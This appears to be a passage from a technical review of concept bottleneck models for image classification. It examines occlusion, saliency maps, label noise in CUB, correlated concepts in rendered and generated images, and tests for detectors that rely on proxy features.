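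A later test supports the less favourable reading. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the part that each concept describes, but only for concepts that were present, so that absent concepts could not dilute the average. The CEM's output still fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part of the bird and about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. They concluded that the CEM's concept outputs barely respond to the evidence for them, and interpreted the earlier figures of Raman and colleagues in the same way.

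The same blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This is possible because its label predictor uses the vectors, which contain information that the concept outputs lack. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept outputs alone, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the CEM. Hiding a wing might therefore change the predicted species while barely changing the concepts that are supposed to explain it.

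Saralajew and colleagues also tested a model they had built to compute each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Its scores run from −1 to 1, so its results are not directly comparable with the CEM's. A concept's score fell by 0.437 on average when they blurred the part it describes, by about 0.08 when they blurred a random area and by about 0.28 when they blurred an unrelated part. The last figure is high for a model that works from small patches, evidently because many scores for wings, bodies and tails came from a patch on the head. Blurring a part of the head lowered the scores of concepts describing that part by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

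Models that get their concepts from a vision-language model, without human labels, also respond weakly when a concept is hidden. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that two of them kept 87% and 90% of a concept's score on CUB after the part of the image showing the concept was blacked out.

### Where saliency maps point

Saliency maps offer a second kind of evidence, without anyone having to alter the part. The simplest method takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. Margeloiu and colleagues used this method and two refinements, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives over a series of images that runs from a baseline, here random noise, to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy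 copies of the photograph.

They drew maps for bill shape as well as for wing pattern and leg colour, and reported that the maps consistently highlighted areas outside the part in question. Both the joint and the independent model had predicted the concepts correctly on the training images used, so wrong predictions do not explain the misplaced maps. The agreement between the three methods is somewhat reassuring, but all three are built on derivatives and could share the same faults. The published maps also cover only a handful of birds.

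Heidemann and colleagues scored these saliency maps with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies inside the true outline of the concept. The accuracy is the share of images with a hit. This test requires an outline for every concept, which neither CUB nor GTSRB has, so they could use it only on their generated shapes. It also checks only one point per map. If an object fills a fifth of the picture, a point chosen at random would hit it 20% of the time, and a detector that drew on the whole scene could score a hit if its brightest point happened to fall on the object. Heidemann and colleagues advised caution because of the known limitations of saliency maps, and recommended combining the Pointing Game with other tests.

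*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adapts the idea to birds using the part locations in CUB. For each concept, it uses a saliency method to find the image region behind the prediction and checks whether the annotated part lies inside. The trustworthiness score is the share of images that pass, averaged over all concepts. A region covering the whole picture would always pass, so the score means little unless the regions are fairly small. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts in standard CBMs failed this test with each of eight underlying image networks.

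Saliency maps and occlusion can disagree because saliency maps use derivatives, which measure the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while occlusion measures the effect of a large change. When an output is very close to 1, even the pixels it depends on can have derivatives near zero. The effect of a large change is closer to what a person wants to know, but occlusion creates a picture unlike any the model has seen.

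### Can the masks themselves mislead?

Covering a bird's tail with a black disc creates an image unlike any of the training photographs, and a network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. The results on generated shapes suggest how large this effect might be. Every training picture had a triangle or a square in each position, so a blank position was new to the models. Blanking out a position that carried no information about the concept still changed the CEM's outputs by 0.355 on average, probably because the gap was unfamiliar.

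A changed output is weak evidence that the detector relied on the hidden part. The same caution applies to the reverse experiment, which hides the background and keeps the bird. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that hiding the background lowered the concept accuracy of its own model, LDCBM, by 5.45% on CUB and by 2.75% on a dataset of animals and another of faces. The other models in the comparison lost more. Some of that loss may come from reliance on the background and some from the strange look of a bird on a blank background, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

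Unfamiliarity with an image might raise or lower a model's output, but it is much harder to use it to explain why confident predictions about tails stay the same after the tails are gone. Those predictions must rely on something still visible in the image.

The one exception is that the mask itself can look like the concept. A black disc over a bill, for example, might pass for a black bill. Raman and colleagues repeated the bird test with masks in the average colour of the training images and found the same pattern, with no sign that the hidden part mattered more than other parts. Blurring can leave a part's colour roughly unchanged, so a detector of wing colour might still predict correctly from the blurred wing itself. That could explain some of the CEM's weak response in Saralajew and colleagues' test, but not the weak response to Raman and colleagues' black masks.

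### Are the labels to blame?

Class-level labels mark every crow as having black wings, even when the wings are hidden, so a model that reports black wings on such a crow is doing what it was trained to do. One could therefore argue that occlusion tests on CUB reveal a fault in the labels and not in concept-based models.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training their small-patch model twice, once with class-level labels and once with the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. Every score comes from one patch, so they could identify that patch without a saliency map. They counted how often it lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept.

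| Part described by the concept | Class-level labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Class-level labels cause much of the problem. A model trained with them tended to rely on the head, which helps identify the species, whatever the concept was about. Labels for each photograph more than doubled the share of body concepts that the model located correctly, but hardly helped with tails and legs. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the small size of these parts and their position at the edge of the bird. A stricter test checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a belly and a back of the same colour. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 51.9% with class-level labels and 56.9% with labels for each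 photograph, so better labels left most of this problem unsolved.

A bigger problem with class-level labels than hidden parts is that they list some attributes as absent that crowdworkers marked as present. Saralajew and colleagues found that these cases made up roughly 65% of the disagreements between class-level labels and crowdworkers' labels. In the other 35%, or about 6% of all the labels, the class-level label listed an attribute as present but the worker did not see it.

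COCO's labels describe the objects in each photograph, so it provides a further check. The ordinary CBM relied more on the right region there, which fits the view that labels matter. But hiding an unrelated object still had two thirds of the effect of hiding the right one, and the CEM again responded weakly to both. None of these studies ran the occlusion test on bird models trained with labels for each photograph, so it is unknown how much of the weak response on CUB would disappear with better labels.

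Tracing the fault to the labels does not make the output more useful, because a person who reads "black wings" will still think it describes the wings in the picture.

### Is it wrong to guess a hidden part?

A birdwatcher who sees only the front half of a crow knows that its tail is black, so it seems harsh to fault a model for making the same kind of inference. Raman and colleagues answered this objection with their general argument for locality, which is that such a prediction may be accurate but can't help explain the model's choice of species.

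A prediction inferred from other features should also be less confident than one based on the visible concept, even when the inference is correct. Suppose 90% of birds with a white chest have a white tail. A detector should output about 0.9 for "white tail" when only the white chest is visible, but it can output 0.99 when the white tail is visible too. On CUB, the class-level labels remove this difference because every image of a species has the same concept labels. A model that confidently identifies the species can therefore be just as confident about a hidden tail as about a visible one.

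The objection does point to a real limit of occlusion, though. If an output stays high when the tail is hidden, the rest of the bird was enough to produce it, but the detector may still use the tail when it is visible. Suppose a white-tail detector computes its raw score by adding 4 for a white tail or subtracting 4 for a tail of another colour, then doing the same for the chest. A bird that is white in both places scores 8, which gives an output of 0.9997. Hiding either the tail or the chest reduces the score to 4 and the output to 0.982, a change of less than 0.02. By the measures of Raman and colleagues, this detector would appear to depend very little on the tail, although the tail contributes half of its score.

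This detector still depends on a proxy, because changing the chest alone can alter its output. But it is less faulty than a detector that never uses the tail, and hiding one part at a time barely distinguishes the two. They would differ clearly on a bird with a white chest and a dark tail. The detector that uses both parts would have a score of 0 and output 0.5, while one that uses only the chest would still confidently predict a white tail.

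## What happens when concepts that usually occur together appear apart?

If nearly all the white-chested birds in a dataset have white tails, few or none have dark ones. To test models on rare or missing combinations, researchers have rendered simple scenes, generated pictures of birds that don't exist, and kept some real combinations out of the training data.

Rendered scenes give the experimenter the most control, because the labels are correct by construction and the experimenter can choose how often two concepts appear together. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, whose labels they class as noisy, incomplete and subjective. When a model fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the data is at fault.

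### Separating a torus from an icosphere

Heidemann and colleagues used the CLEVR generator, a program that renders simple solid objects, to make 10,000 images for a full dataset. Each image shows two to four objects of random size, material and colour. The six concepts are the objects' possible shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere. Each network is a ResNet-18, a small standard design, and predicts all six concepts. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset, with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

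The first experiment varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and left the other shapes uncorrelated. Every network was then tested on an uncorrelated test set, in which the presence of one shape doesn't help predict the presence of another.

With the full training data, accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere held until the correlation reached about 0.9 and then fell. With half the training data or less, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at weaker correlations.

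In a later experiment with a separate network for each shape, accuracy on uncorrelated images fell sharply as the training correlation rose from about 0.88 to 0.94. The icosphere detector was right on 93.4% of these images after training at 0.88, but on only 71.9% after training at 0.94. When cubes were correlated with cones, a cube detector's accuracy dropped from 91.9% at 0.89 to 75.6% at 0.94. In a balanced set of 10,000 images, raising the correlation from 0.88 to 0.94 cuts the number of independent samples from about 600 to about 300.

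The 0.9 figure can't be used as a safety limit for other data. It changed with the amount of training data, and it comes from one pair of shapes in scenes where nothing else was correlated. Bird photographs have many correlated attributes, some of them harder to make out than an icosphere.

### Shapes that never appear apart in training

For each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes, Heidemann and colleagues also made a dataset in which the two shapes had a correlation of 1, so every training image contained both or neither. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on uncorrelated test images for the shape in each row. The column gives the shape that always accompanied it in training.

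| Shape tested | With cube | With sphere | With cylinder | With cone | With torus | With icosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | – | 66.1 | 70.5 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 66.2 |
| Sphere | 78.4 | – | 71.7 | 52.0 | 43.3 | 72.5 |
| Cylinder | 74.4 | 70.9 | – | 44.5 | 46.9 | 70.3 |
| Cone | 99.8 | 91.1 | 98.5 | – | 67.2 | 87.1 |
| Torus | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 77.5 | – | 99.5 |
| Icosphere | 76.9 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 43.1 | – |

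In some pairs, the network learned to recognise one shape much better than the other. After training with the torus and icosphere together, it was right about the torus on 99.5% of the test images and about the icosphere on 43.1%. In other pairs, accuracy fell for both shapes, as with the cube (66.1%) and sphere (78.4%). Accuracy for the torus stayed above 99% with every partner except the cone, which is also easy to recognise. When those two always appeared together, accuracy fell for both.

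These results look varied, but the two accuracies in a pair add up to nearly the same total every time, between 142.6% and 146.2%. There is a simple reason why they might. Since the two labels never differ in training, nothing in the loss pushes the two outputs apart. Suppose that the network therefore gives the same answer for both. On test images where the two labels agree, it can be right about both shapes. Where they differ, it is right about exactly one. If s is the share of test images on which the labels agree, and the network gets all of those right, then

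accuracy on the first shape + accuracy on the second = 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s.

The value of s is probably a little below one half, because each image has room for only a few shapes. If the generator picks two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, two given shapes have the same label in 4/9 (44.4%) of the images. The total should then be 144.4%, which is close to the average of 144.0% over the 15 pairs.

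The pairs differ mainly in how the total accuracy is divided between the two concepts. A torus detector labeled "icosphere" would be right 44.4% of the time, close to the 43.1% in the table. An output that means "there is a sphere or an icosphere" would be right about each shape 72.2% of the time, as would one that means "there are both". The measured values are 72.5% and 72.0%. Heidemann and colleagues described such a network as having learned both concepts "only to an extent", but the totals suggest that it learned a single concept and used it to predict both.

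A correlation of 1 is therefore an unfair test of the network, since a person with only those images and labels could not work out which label belongs to which shape either. The results at 0.94 are more informative, because a few hundred images in that data do show which label belongs to which shape, and the network still made many mistakes.

### Damage to a third shape

Some shapes lost accuracy although they were not part of the correlated pair. Accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2% when cubes always appeared with tori, and to 80.7% when cubes always appeared with cones. Likewise, accuracy on cubes was about 74% when cylinders always appeared with cones or tori. Spheres and icospheres showed the same pattern, but with smaller losses. Accuracy on spheres was 82.3% when icospheres always appeared with tori.

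This damage was worst when the network could no longer recognize a similar shape at all. When cubes were correlated with spheres, the network was still right about cubes 66.1% of the time, and its accuracy on cylinders stayed at 97.6%.

Heidemann and colleagues conjectured that a network normally uses some of the same features for cubes and cylinders because they look alike. If a correlation removes the need to learn cubes, the network would then lack those features for cylinders too. Training one network per shape made the drops less severe, so sharing a network does seem to matter. The rest of the explanation is less certain, because a network trained only on cylinders still recognises them well without cube labels.

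Whatever the cause, a table of correlations gives no warning of this kind of damage. The cylinder was uncorrelated with all five other shapes.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

Coloured solids on a plain floor look little like photographs of birds, so Bader and colleagues built SUB, a set of 38,400 photorealistic generated pictures. SUB covers 33 CUB species and 32 replacement attributes in 768 combinations, such as a Cardinal with a needle-shaped bill, with 50 pictures of each.

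They made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to match a written description. The description alone was often not enough to get an unusual combination. When they asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the generator produced an ordinary Blue Jay, so it had much the same difficulty as the models they wanted to test.

Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two pictures at once from the same initial noise. One description asks for the species with the new attribute. The other asks for a bird on which that attribute is easy to draw, either an unspecified bird with a yellow crown or, for patterns and bill shapes, a species that naturally has them. At each step, the generator estimates the noise left in each picture. The method compares the two estimates point by point, averages them at the points where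 they differ least, and leaves them alone elsewhere. The share of points that it averages depends on a time t that runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture):

- Above an upper limit t_max, the method averages all points, so both pictures develop identically.
- Between t_max and a lower limit t_min, the share is ((t − t_min)/(t_max − t_min))¹⁰.
- Below t_min, the two pictures develop independently.

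The exponent of 10 makes the share fall quickly. Halfway between the limits, the share is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The upper limit was 0.9 for colours and shapes. It was 0.6 for patterns, which are harder to transfer and need a longer shared phase. The method discards the second picture at the end.

Bader and colleagues first chose the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial pictures, and 45 attributes that a model trained to answer questions about images could reliably identify in real photographs. They generated 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, then used the same model to check which attribute the bird had. They kept the 50 pictures in which the model identified the intended attribute with the most confidence, and dropped any combination with fewer than 50 correct pictures. They removed more attributes and combinations after volunteers checked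 40 pictures of each attribute. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual list of 112, volunteers judged the new attribute to be correctly shown 98.9% of the time in the final set.

### Reading the two scores together

SUB has two scores, which for CBMs cover those 17 attributes. The first is the share of pictures in which the model reports the new attribute, for example the yellow crown. The second is the share in which it does not report the old one, the blue crown. A perfect detector would get 100% on both. The table also shows the average of the two scores and the accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs for the attributes used in SUB.

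| Tested | Training labels | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Average | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% | 96.1% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% | 77.9% |
| CBM, independent | For each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% | 81.6% |
| CBM, joint | For each photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% | 83.4% |
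| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% | 79.4% |

The independently trained CBM correctly predicted 95.9% of the attributes in ordinary photographs, but it missed the new attribute in most of the SUB pictures and still reported the old one in almost half. People did not have this trouble. Their task was slightly easier because they picked one attribute from a list, so choosing "yellow crown" automatically ruled out "blue crown". Even so, they scored more than 50 points higher than the CBM at identifying the new attributes, which shows that these were clearly visible.

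A chance level of 50% on each score is misleading, because a detector that always answers "absent" gets 0% on the first score and 100% on the second without looking at the picture. Bader and colleagues used that level to conclude that every CBM detected the new attribute worse than chance. One of their CBMs, with a separate network for each concept, almost always answered "absent", scoring 0.39% and 100%. It still labelled 78.3% of the attributes in ordinary photographs correctly, so roughly 22% of those labels must be "present". A detector that guessed "present" at that rate would score about 22% and 78%. Compared with those figures instead of 50%, 40.8% is a better result and 87.2% is a weaker one.

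The average of the two scores is a better guide. If a detector reports "present" with probability p whatever the picture shows, its scores are p and 1 − p, which average 50%. A detector that identified the species and reported its usual attributes would do worse, averaging 0%, because it would always report the old attribute and never the new one.

For the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, the CBM still predicted a blue crown along with the rest of the usual concepts. If it had always done this, both its scores would have been zero. They were 40.8% and 51.6%, so the CBM evidently responded to the pictures in some way much of the time.

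The SUB scores don't show whether a model that predicts a yellow crown detected the crown itself or mistook the bird for another species with a yellow crown and output that species' attributes. Counting changes in the outputs for the wings, bill and tail would distinguish the two explanations, but the scores cover only the attribute that Bader and colleagues replaced.

Labels for each photograph raised the independent CBM's average modestly, from 46% to 53%, mainly because the model predicted the old attribute less often.

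Bader and colleagues also trained four CBMs on soft labels, which record how confident the annotators were. These predicted the new attribute in only 6% to 13% of the pictures and omitted the old one in 92% to 94%, so they almost always predicted "absent". For one of them, which scored 11.2% and 91.6%, the preprint's text describes the training labels as class-level, but its table lists them as labels for each photograph. This discrepancy matters little, because the other independent CBM with soft labels scored almost the same, 12.9% and 94.0%. It also doesn't cast doubt on the rows in the table above, because the CBMs marked as class-level have an accuracy of about 97% on all 112 attributes, which matches the results that Koh and colleagues got with such labels.

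### Other reasons for a low score

All the models in the table learned from real photographs, but SUB's pictures are generated. These pictures may differ in texture, lighting or pose in ways that a person would never notice but that still affect a network's predictions. A CBM's accuracy might therefore fall on generated birds even if nobody had changed their crowns.

SUB has no generated pictures of birds with their usual attributes to serve as a comparison, so its scores can't separate the effect of the new combination from the effect of the generator. This matters most for the CEM, which has by far the best average. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 77.9%, no better than the CBM that almost always predicted "absent". If the CEM often misses attributes in real photographs, it may also miss the blue crown on an unaltered Blue Jay, and removing the crown's colour would then explain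 little of its 87.2% on the second score. This is a real possibility, because the CEM's outputs changed little when other researchers hid or blurred a part.

The replacement also didn't always leave the rest of the bird unchanged. When volunteers judged whether the pictures still looked like the intended species, 27 of the 33 species passed more than half of the time, and only ten passed more than 90% of the time. Bader and colleagues replied that the exact species is unimportant as long as the new attribute is visible in an unfamiliar combination. This is fair for the first score, since a yellow crown should count as one on any bird, but the unintended changes weaken the claim that each picture isolates a single concept.

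Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used SUB in a way that avoids two of these difficulties. They counted how often a model gave the new attribute a higher score than the old one. A general tendency to answer "absent" doesn't affect this count, because it lowers both scores. They repeated the count on real photographs, where the new attribute should almost never score higher.

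A network given the whole bird ranked the new attribute higher in 44.4% of the SUB pictures. A set of networks, each given a crop of one body region, did so in 55.9%. A third model, which scores each attribute by how well some location in the image matches a learned template, reached 60.1%, but it also ranked the wrong attribute higher in 31.6% of the real photographs, compared with 13.9% for the networks given crops. Its lead on SUB therefore came partly from a general tendency to misidentify birds' attributes. None of the three came near the human results. The real photographs provide a baseline for comparing the models, which the original scores lack.

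### New combinations in familiar pictures

If the training and test pictures come from the same source, the generator can no longer explain a failure. Ngo and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a set of rendered imaginary birds, for both. Each bird has five parts, which come in 4, 3, 4, 9 and 6 variants, so there are 2,592 possible combinations. Each of the 50 classes is a different combination. They held out ten classes at a time and trained on the other 40, making sure that every variant still appeared in training, so the test birds differed from the training birds only in how the parts were combined.

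On birds from the training classes, a jointly trained CBM identified each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On the new classes, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. A CEM's average accuracy fell from about 97% to about 70%. Networks that received only a crop of the part were right at least 98% of the time on the same new birds, so the parts themselves were still easy to recognise.

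To find out whether the CBM was copying, Ngo and colleagues looked at pairs of parts. Suppose that a certain beak usually comes with wing number 2 in training, and that a new bird has this beak but wing number 5. They measured how often the model answered "wing 2", then hid the beak and measured again. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is

λ = P(usual partner reported) − P(usual partner reported when the other part is hidden).

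A model that reads each part separately should have a λ of about zero. The value was −0.004 for the networks with crops, 0.055 for the CBM and 0.048 for the CEM. With both parts visible, the CBM reported the usual partner in 12% to 16% of cases, so hiding one part removed a good share of these errors but far from all. The remaining three parts may still have led the CBM to the same wrong answer.

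The wrongly predicted parts also often formed a complete description of another bird. Ngo and colleagues compared each list of predicted parts with the table of 50 classes and named a class only if exactly one matched. The CBM's list matched exactly one class for 46% of the new birds, and that class was wrong 93.3% of the time. In a retrained version, 99.8% of the wrong answers were classes from the training set, so the model had described a bird it had been trained on, as the CBM did with the Blue Jay.

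Some of this comes from the labels. FunnyBirds removes parts from 41% of its training images, and the standard CBM still had to predict the missing parts from the class. When Ngo and colleagues trained it only on visible parts and ignored its answers about parts that a separate network could not find, the share of wrong classes fell from 93% to 60%. But λ was still between 0.034 and 0.045, so much of the copying remained after they corrected the labels.

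A similar test used photographs of real traffic signs from a dataset with 244 kinds of sign. Each training run left out 49 kinds, and each sign was described by five groups of concepts, including its frame and its pictogram. When the CBM's predictions for an unfamiliar combination of concepts matched exactly one kind of sign, they were wrong 99.8% of the time. Of the wrong pictograms it predicted, 84% had appeared with the same frame in training. If the model had simply favoured common pictograms, the figure would have been 18%.

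This is the clearest evidence of copying in real photographs, since nobody had generated or altered the signs. But copying can't explain every mistake. Networks that read each group of concepts separately still named the wrong sign 67% of the time, mostly because they misread the pictogram. They misread 26% of the pictograms with more than 259 training signs and 67% to 77% of the rarer ones, so many pictograms were hard to learn even for a network that couldn't use the frame.

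## Why does ordinary test accuracy miss the problem, and what would reveal it?

CBMs that label nearly all attributes correctly in ordinary bird photographs can miss most of the new attributes in SUB's generated pictures. The ordinary photographs come from the same collection as the training images, so concepts that occur together in the training images also occur together in the test images. The test set therefore has few images on which confusing those concepts causes an error.

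### What the average leaves out

For a given pair of concepts, let w be the share of independent samples in the test set, the images with exactly one of the two. Then

accuracy = (1 − w) · (accuracy on dependent samples) + w · (accuracy on independent samples).

When each concept is present in half of the images, w is (1 − r)/2, which is 5.5% at a correlation of 0.89. A hypothetical detector that is right on 97% of the dependent samples and 50% of the independent ones would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.945 × 97% + 0.055 × 50%, or 94.4%. Guessing on every image that separates the two concepts lowers its accuracy by only 2.6 points. On an uncorrelated test set, where the two kinds of sample are equally common, its accuracy would be 73.5%.

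The table compares it with two other invented detectors.

| Detector | Dependent samples | Independent samples | Accuracy at r = 0.89 | Accuracy at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors evenly | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Guesses when the concepts come apart | 97% | 50% | 94.4% | 73.5% |
| Copies the other concept | 100% | 0% | 94.5% | 50% |

On a standard test set, the copying detector has the highest score of the three, by a tenth of a point.

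Averaging accuracy over concepts hides the fault further. Suppose that 111 of the 112 bird detectors are right 97% of the time and the last predicts its concept from the features that accompany it. The average on ordinary test images is then 96.98%. Even on uncorrelated images, where that detector scores 73.5%, the average would drop only to 96.8%. Better test images therefore help little unless someone also checks the accuracy of each concept separately.

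Skirzyński and colleagues found a real case of this in the corrections given to a CBM. They generated pictures of robots and trained models to tell two fictional types apart by their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model then corrected the predicted concepts, each with about 80% accuracy. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was right only half the time about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. With at most one correction per robot, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees and left the rest alone, the CBM's accuracy was 84.0% with the expert's corrections and 88.5% with the language model's.

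CUB's class-level labels are a further problem because a detector can match them fully by recognising the species, while the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph match them only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found that counting only the answers the workers were certain of raises the match rate to only about 84%, so doubtful answers explain little of the mismatch.

Species accuracy is no better as a check. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy, while common CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because one worker's yes-or-no answers are noisy and omit differences in the strength of evidence that a network could legitimately use. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation, which accuracy alone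 can't provide.

The 2025 paper *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns a similar comparison into a test for leakage. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first few concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the model's predictions. If the predictions do better, they carry extra information about the class. With class-level labels, however, the true labels already identify the species once enough concepts are included, so the predictions can't do better. The test also doesn't show whether a bill detector relies on the bill.

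### Splitting the test set

Heidemann and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the existing labels. For each pair of concepts, they measured a detector's accuracy separately on the dependent and the independent samples. If the detector has learned its own concept, the presence of the other concept should not affect it, so the two accuracies should be similar.

They used balanced accuracy within each group, because otherwise the many images that show neither concept would dominate the dependent samples. For a detector of concept A paired with concept B, the comparison is between

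- the average of its accuracy on images with both concepts and on images with neither, and
- the average of its accuracy on images with only A and on images with only B.

On CUB, average accuracy on the independent samples fell as the correlation rose. For negatively correlated pairs, the detectors instead did worse on the dependent samples. We would expect this from copying, because when two concepts normally exclude each other, the exceptions are the images on which their labels agree. The gap was widest for correlations near 1 and −1, but the evidence at the negative end is limited because only one pair had a correlation below −0.6, compared with 119 above 0.6.

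Class-level labels make these results harder to interpret. In the earlier invented example, 10% of the pictures showed a blue forehead, 10% a blue crown and 9% both. If each of 200 species has the same number of photographs, 18 species have both features, two have only the blue forehead and two have only the blue crown. The accuracy on independent samples then depends on four species. If one of them is hard to recognise, the score will be low whether or not the detector confuses foreheads with crowns. Averaging over 119 pairs reduces this risk, but less than averaging over 119 unrelated pairs would, because many of the pairs (yellow belly with yellow breast, yellow belly with yellow underparts) involve the same birds.

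A more serious limit is that the test can't detect a model that relies on the species. CUB's test photographs show the same 200 species as its training photographs. If a detector recognises a species with a blue crown and no blue forehead and outputs the attributes listed for that species, it is correct on the independent samples too. The gap on CUB is therefore evidence that detectors confuse concepts with one another, but it doesn't measure what they infer from the species. Their total reliance on proxies could be much larger than the gap.

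The test also requires images with both concepts, with neither, with only the first and with only the second. GTSRB's 43 concepts form 903 pairs, but Heidemann and colleagues could test only 18 of them, and two of those had a correlation above 0.6. The results hinted at the same trend as on CUB, with wide margins of error. The octagon and the word "stop" were not among the 18 because they always appear together. Their detectors are among those that most need testing, but no split of the existing photographs makes the test possible.

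### The numerals 1 and 2

Of the 18 testable pairs, the numerals 1 and 2 had the highest correlation, 0.64. Both appear on the 120 km/h sign. Only two kinds of sign provide independent samples for this pair. The 100 sign has the 1 without the 2, and the 20 sign, one of the rarest in the dataset, has the 2 without the 1.

Heidemann and colleagues ran both the split test and a removal test on it, and the results conflicted over which numeral the networks had learned badly. In the split test, the detector of the 1 was about equally accurate on both groups, while the detector of the 2 did worse on the independent samples, which makes the 2 seem badly learned. For the removal test, they erased each numeral from an image by hand. Erasing the 1 barely changed either output, even its own, while erasing the 2 changed both. This suggests that the networks had failed to learn the 1.

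This apparent contradiction led them to suspect a combination of concepts, or features outside their list. They had trained five networks that differed only in random seed, and the outputs for the image without the 2 varied widely from network to network. In some networks, neither numeral seemed to affect the predictions.

The number of digits may be such a feature. Every sign with a 1 in this dataset has a three-digit speed limit, and no other sign does. A detector that reported a 1 whenever it found three narrow digits would be right on the 100, 120 and 20 signs, so it would pass the split test. Erasing the 1 from a 120 sign leaves two narrow digits off to one side, which might be enough to keep the detector's output high. This is a guess, but such a feature would explain both results for the 1, and it would not appear in any table of correlations among the 43 concepts.

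The results for the 2 may not conflict either. The detector's output fell when the 2 disappeared, so at least some of the networks used the numeral. They could still be inaccurate on signs that read 20 because they had few to learn from. A low score on independent samples can mean that a detector relies on a proxy, or that it uses the right evidence but hasn't learned it well. Only a test that alters the image can distinguish these explanations.

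### Four measures of a known fault

Heidemann and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison with rendered scenes because they knew in advance which detector was faulty. They chose the networks trained on half of the data, 5,000 images, with a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere, which left about 275 independent samples to learn from. An uncorrelated test set had already shown that these networks detected the icosphere poorly.

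On a standard test set, with the same correlation as the training data, ordinary accuracy gave no sign of trouble. The other three measures all did:

- Accuracy on the icosphere was lower for independent samples than for dependent ones.
- Removing the icosphere from the scene often failed to change the prediction to "absent".
- In the Pointing Game, the brightest point of the saliency map often lay outside the icosphere.

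The split test identifies the torus as the likely proxy because it separates images in which the icosphere and torus appear together from those in which only one appears. Concept removal shows that the rest of the scene was enough to produce the prediction. A detector that copied the torus perfectly would have a concept removal accuracy of 0%, because every scene in which it correctly reported an icosphere would still contain the torus after the icosphere was removed. The Pointing Game is the weakest of the three measures, given the doubts about saliency maps, but its errors have different causes from those of the other two, so its agreement with them adds some support.

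The measures may have agreed here, but not on the traffic signs, because these scenes were so simple. Only one pair of shapes was correlated, each image had its own accurate labels, and the program could delete an object without leaving a trace. A numeral on a real sign has many other clues around it.

Heidemann and colleagues also picked this case because the fault was large enough to detect. The comparison therefore shows that the tests can catch a bad detector, but gives little evidence of how often they would wrongly flag a good one. It also gives no threshold for when a gap between the two groups of samples matters. A researcher who finds a five-point gap on real data has to decide whether it matters without an uncorrelated test set to check against.

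### Swapping detectors between models

A recent result looks at first like good news for CUB. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several CBMs separately on the same concepts, then connected the detector of one model to the label predictor of another. If gₐ and fₐ are the two parts of model a, and g_b is the detector of model b, then

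swap drop = accuracy of fₐ(gₐ(x)) − accuracy of fₐ(g_b(x)).

A concept should mean the same thing in every model. If "black bill" stands for a black bill in two models, the detector from one should work with the label predictor from the other. But joint training can lead a detector to encode something else in the "black bill" value, which its own label predictor learns to interpret. Accuracy would fall if that detector were paired with another model's label predictor, which has not learned to interpret the value that way.

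On CUB, swapping concept detectors between five jointly trained CBMs barely lowered accuracy. The models classified species correctly 70.7% of the time with their own detectors and 70.2% with swapped ones. Accuracy was about 71% with four of the detectors and about 67% with the fifth, whichever label predictor they were connected to. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also checked each concept separately, and counted it as unreliable if its balanced accuracy was below 60% or no better than chance in a statistical test. None of the 112 concepts was unreliable by these criteria, and their average balanced accuracy was 91%.

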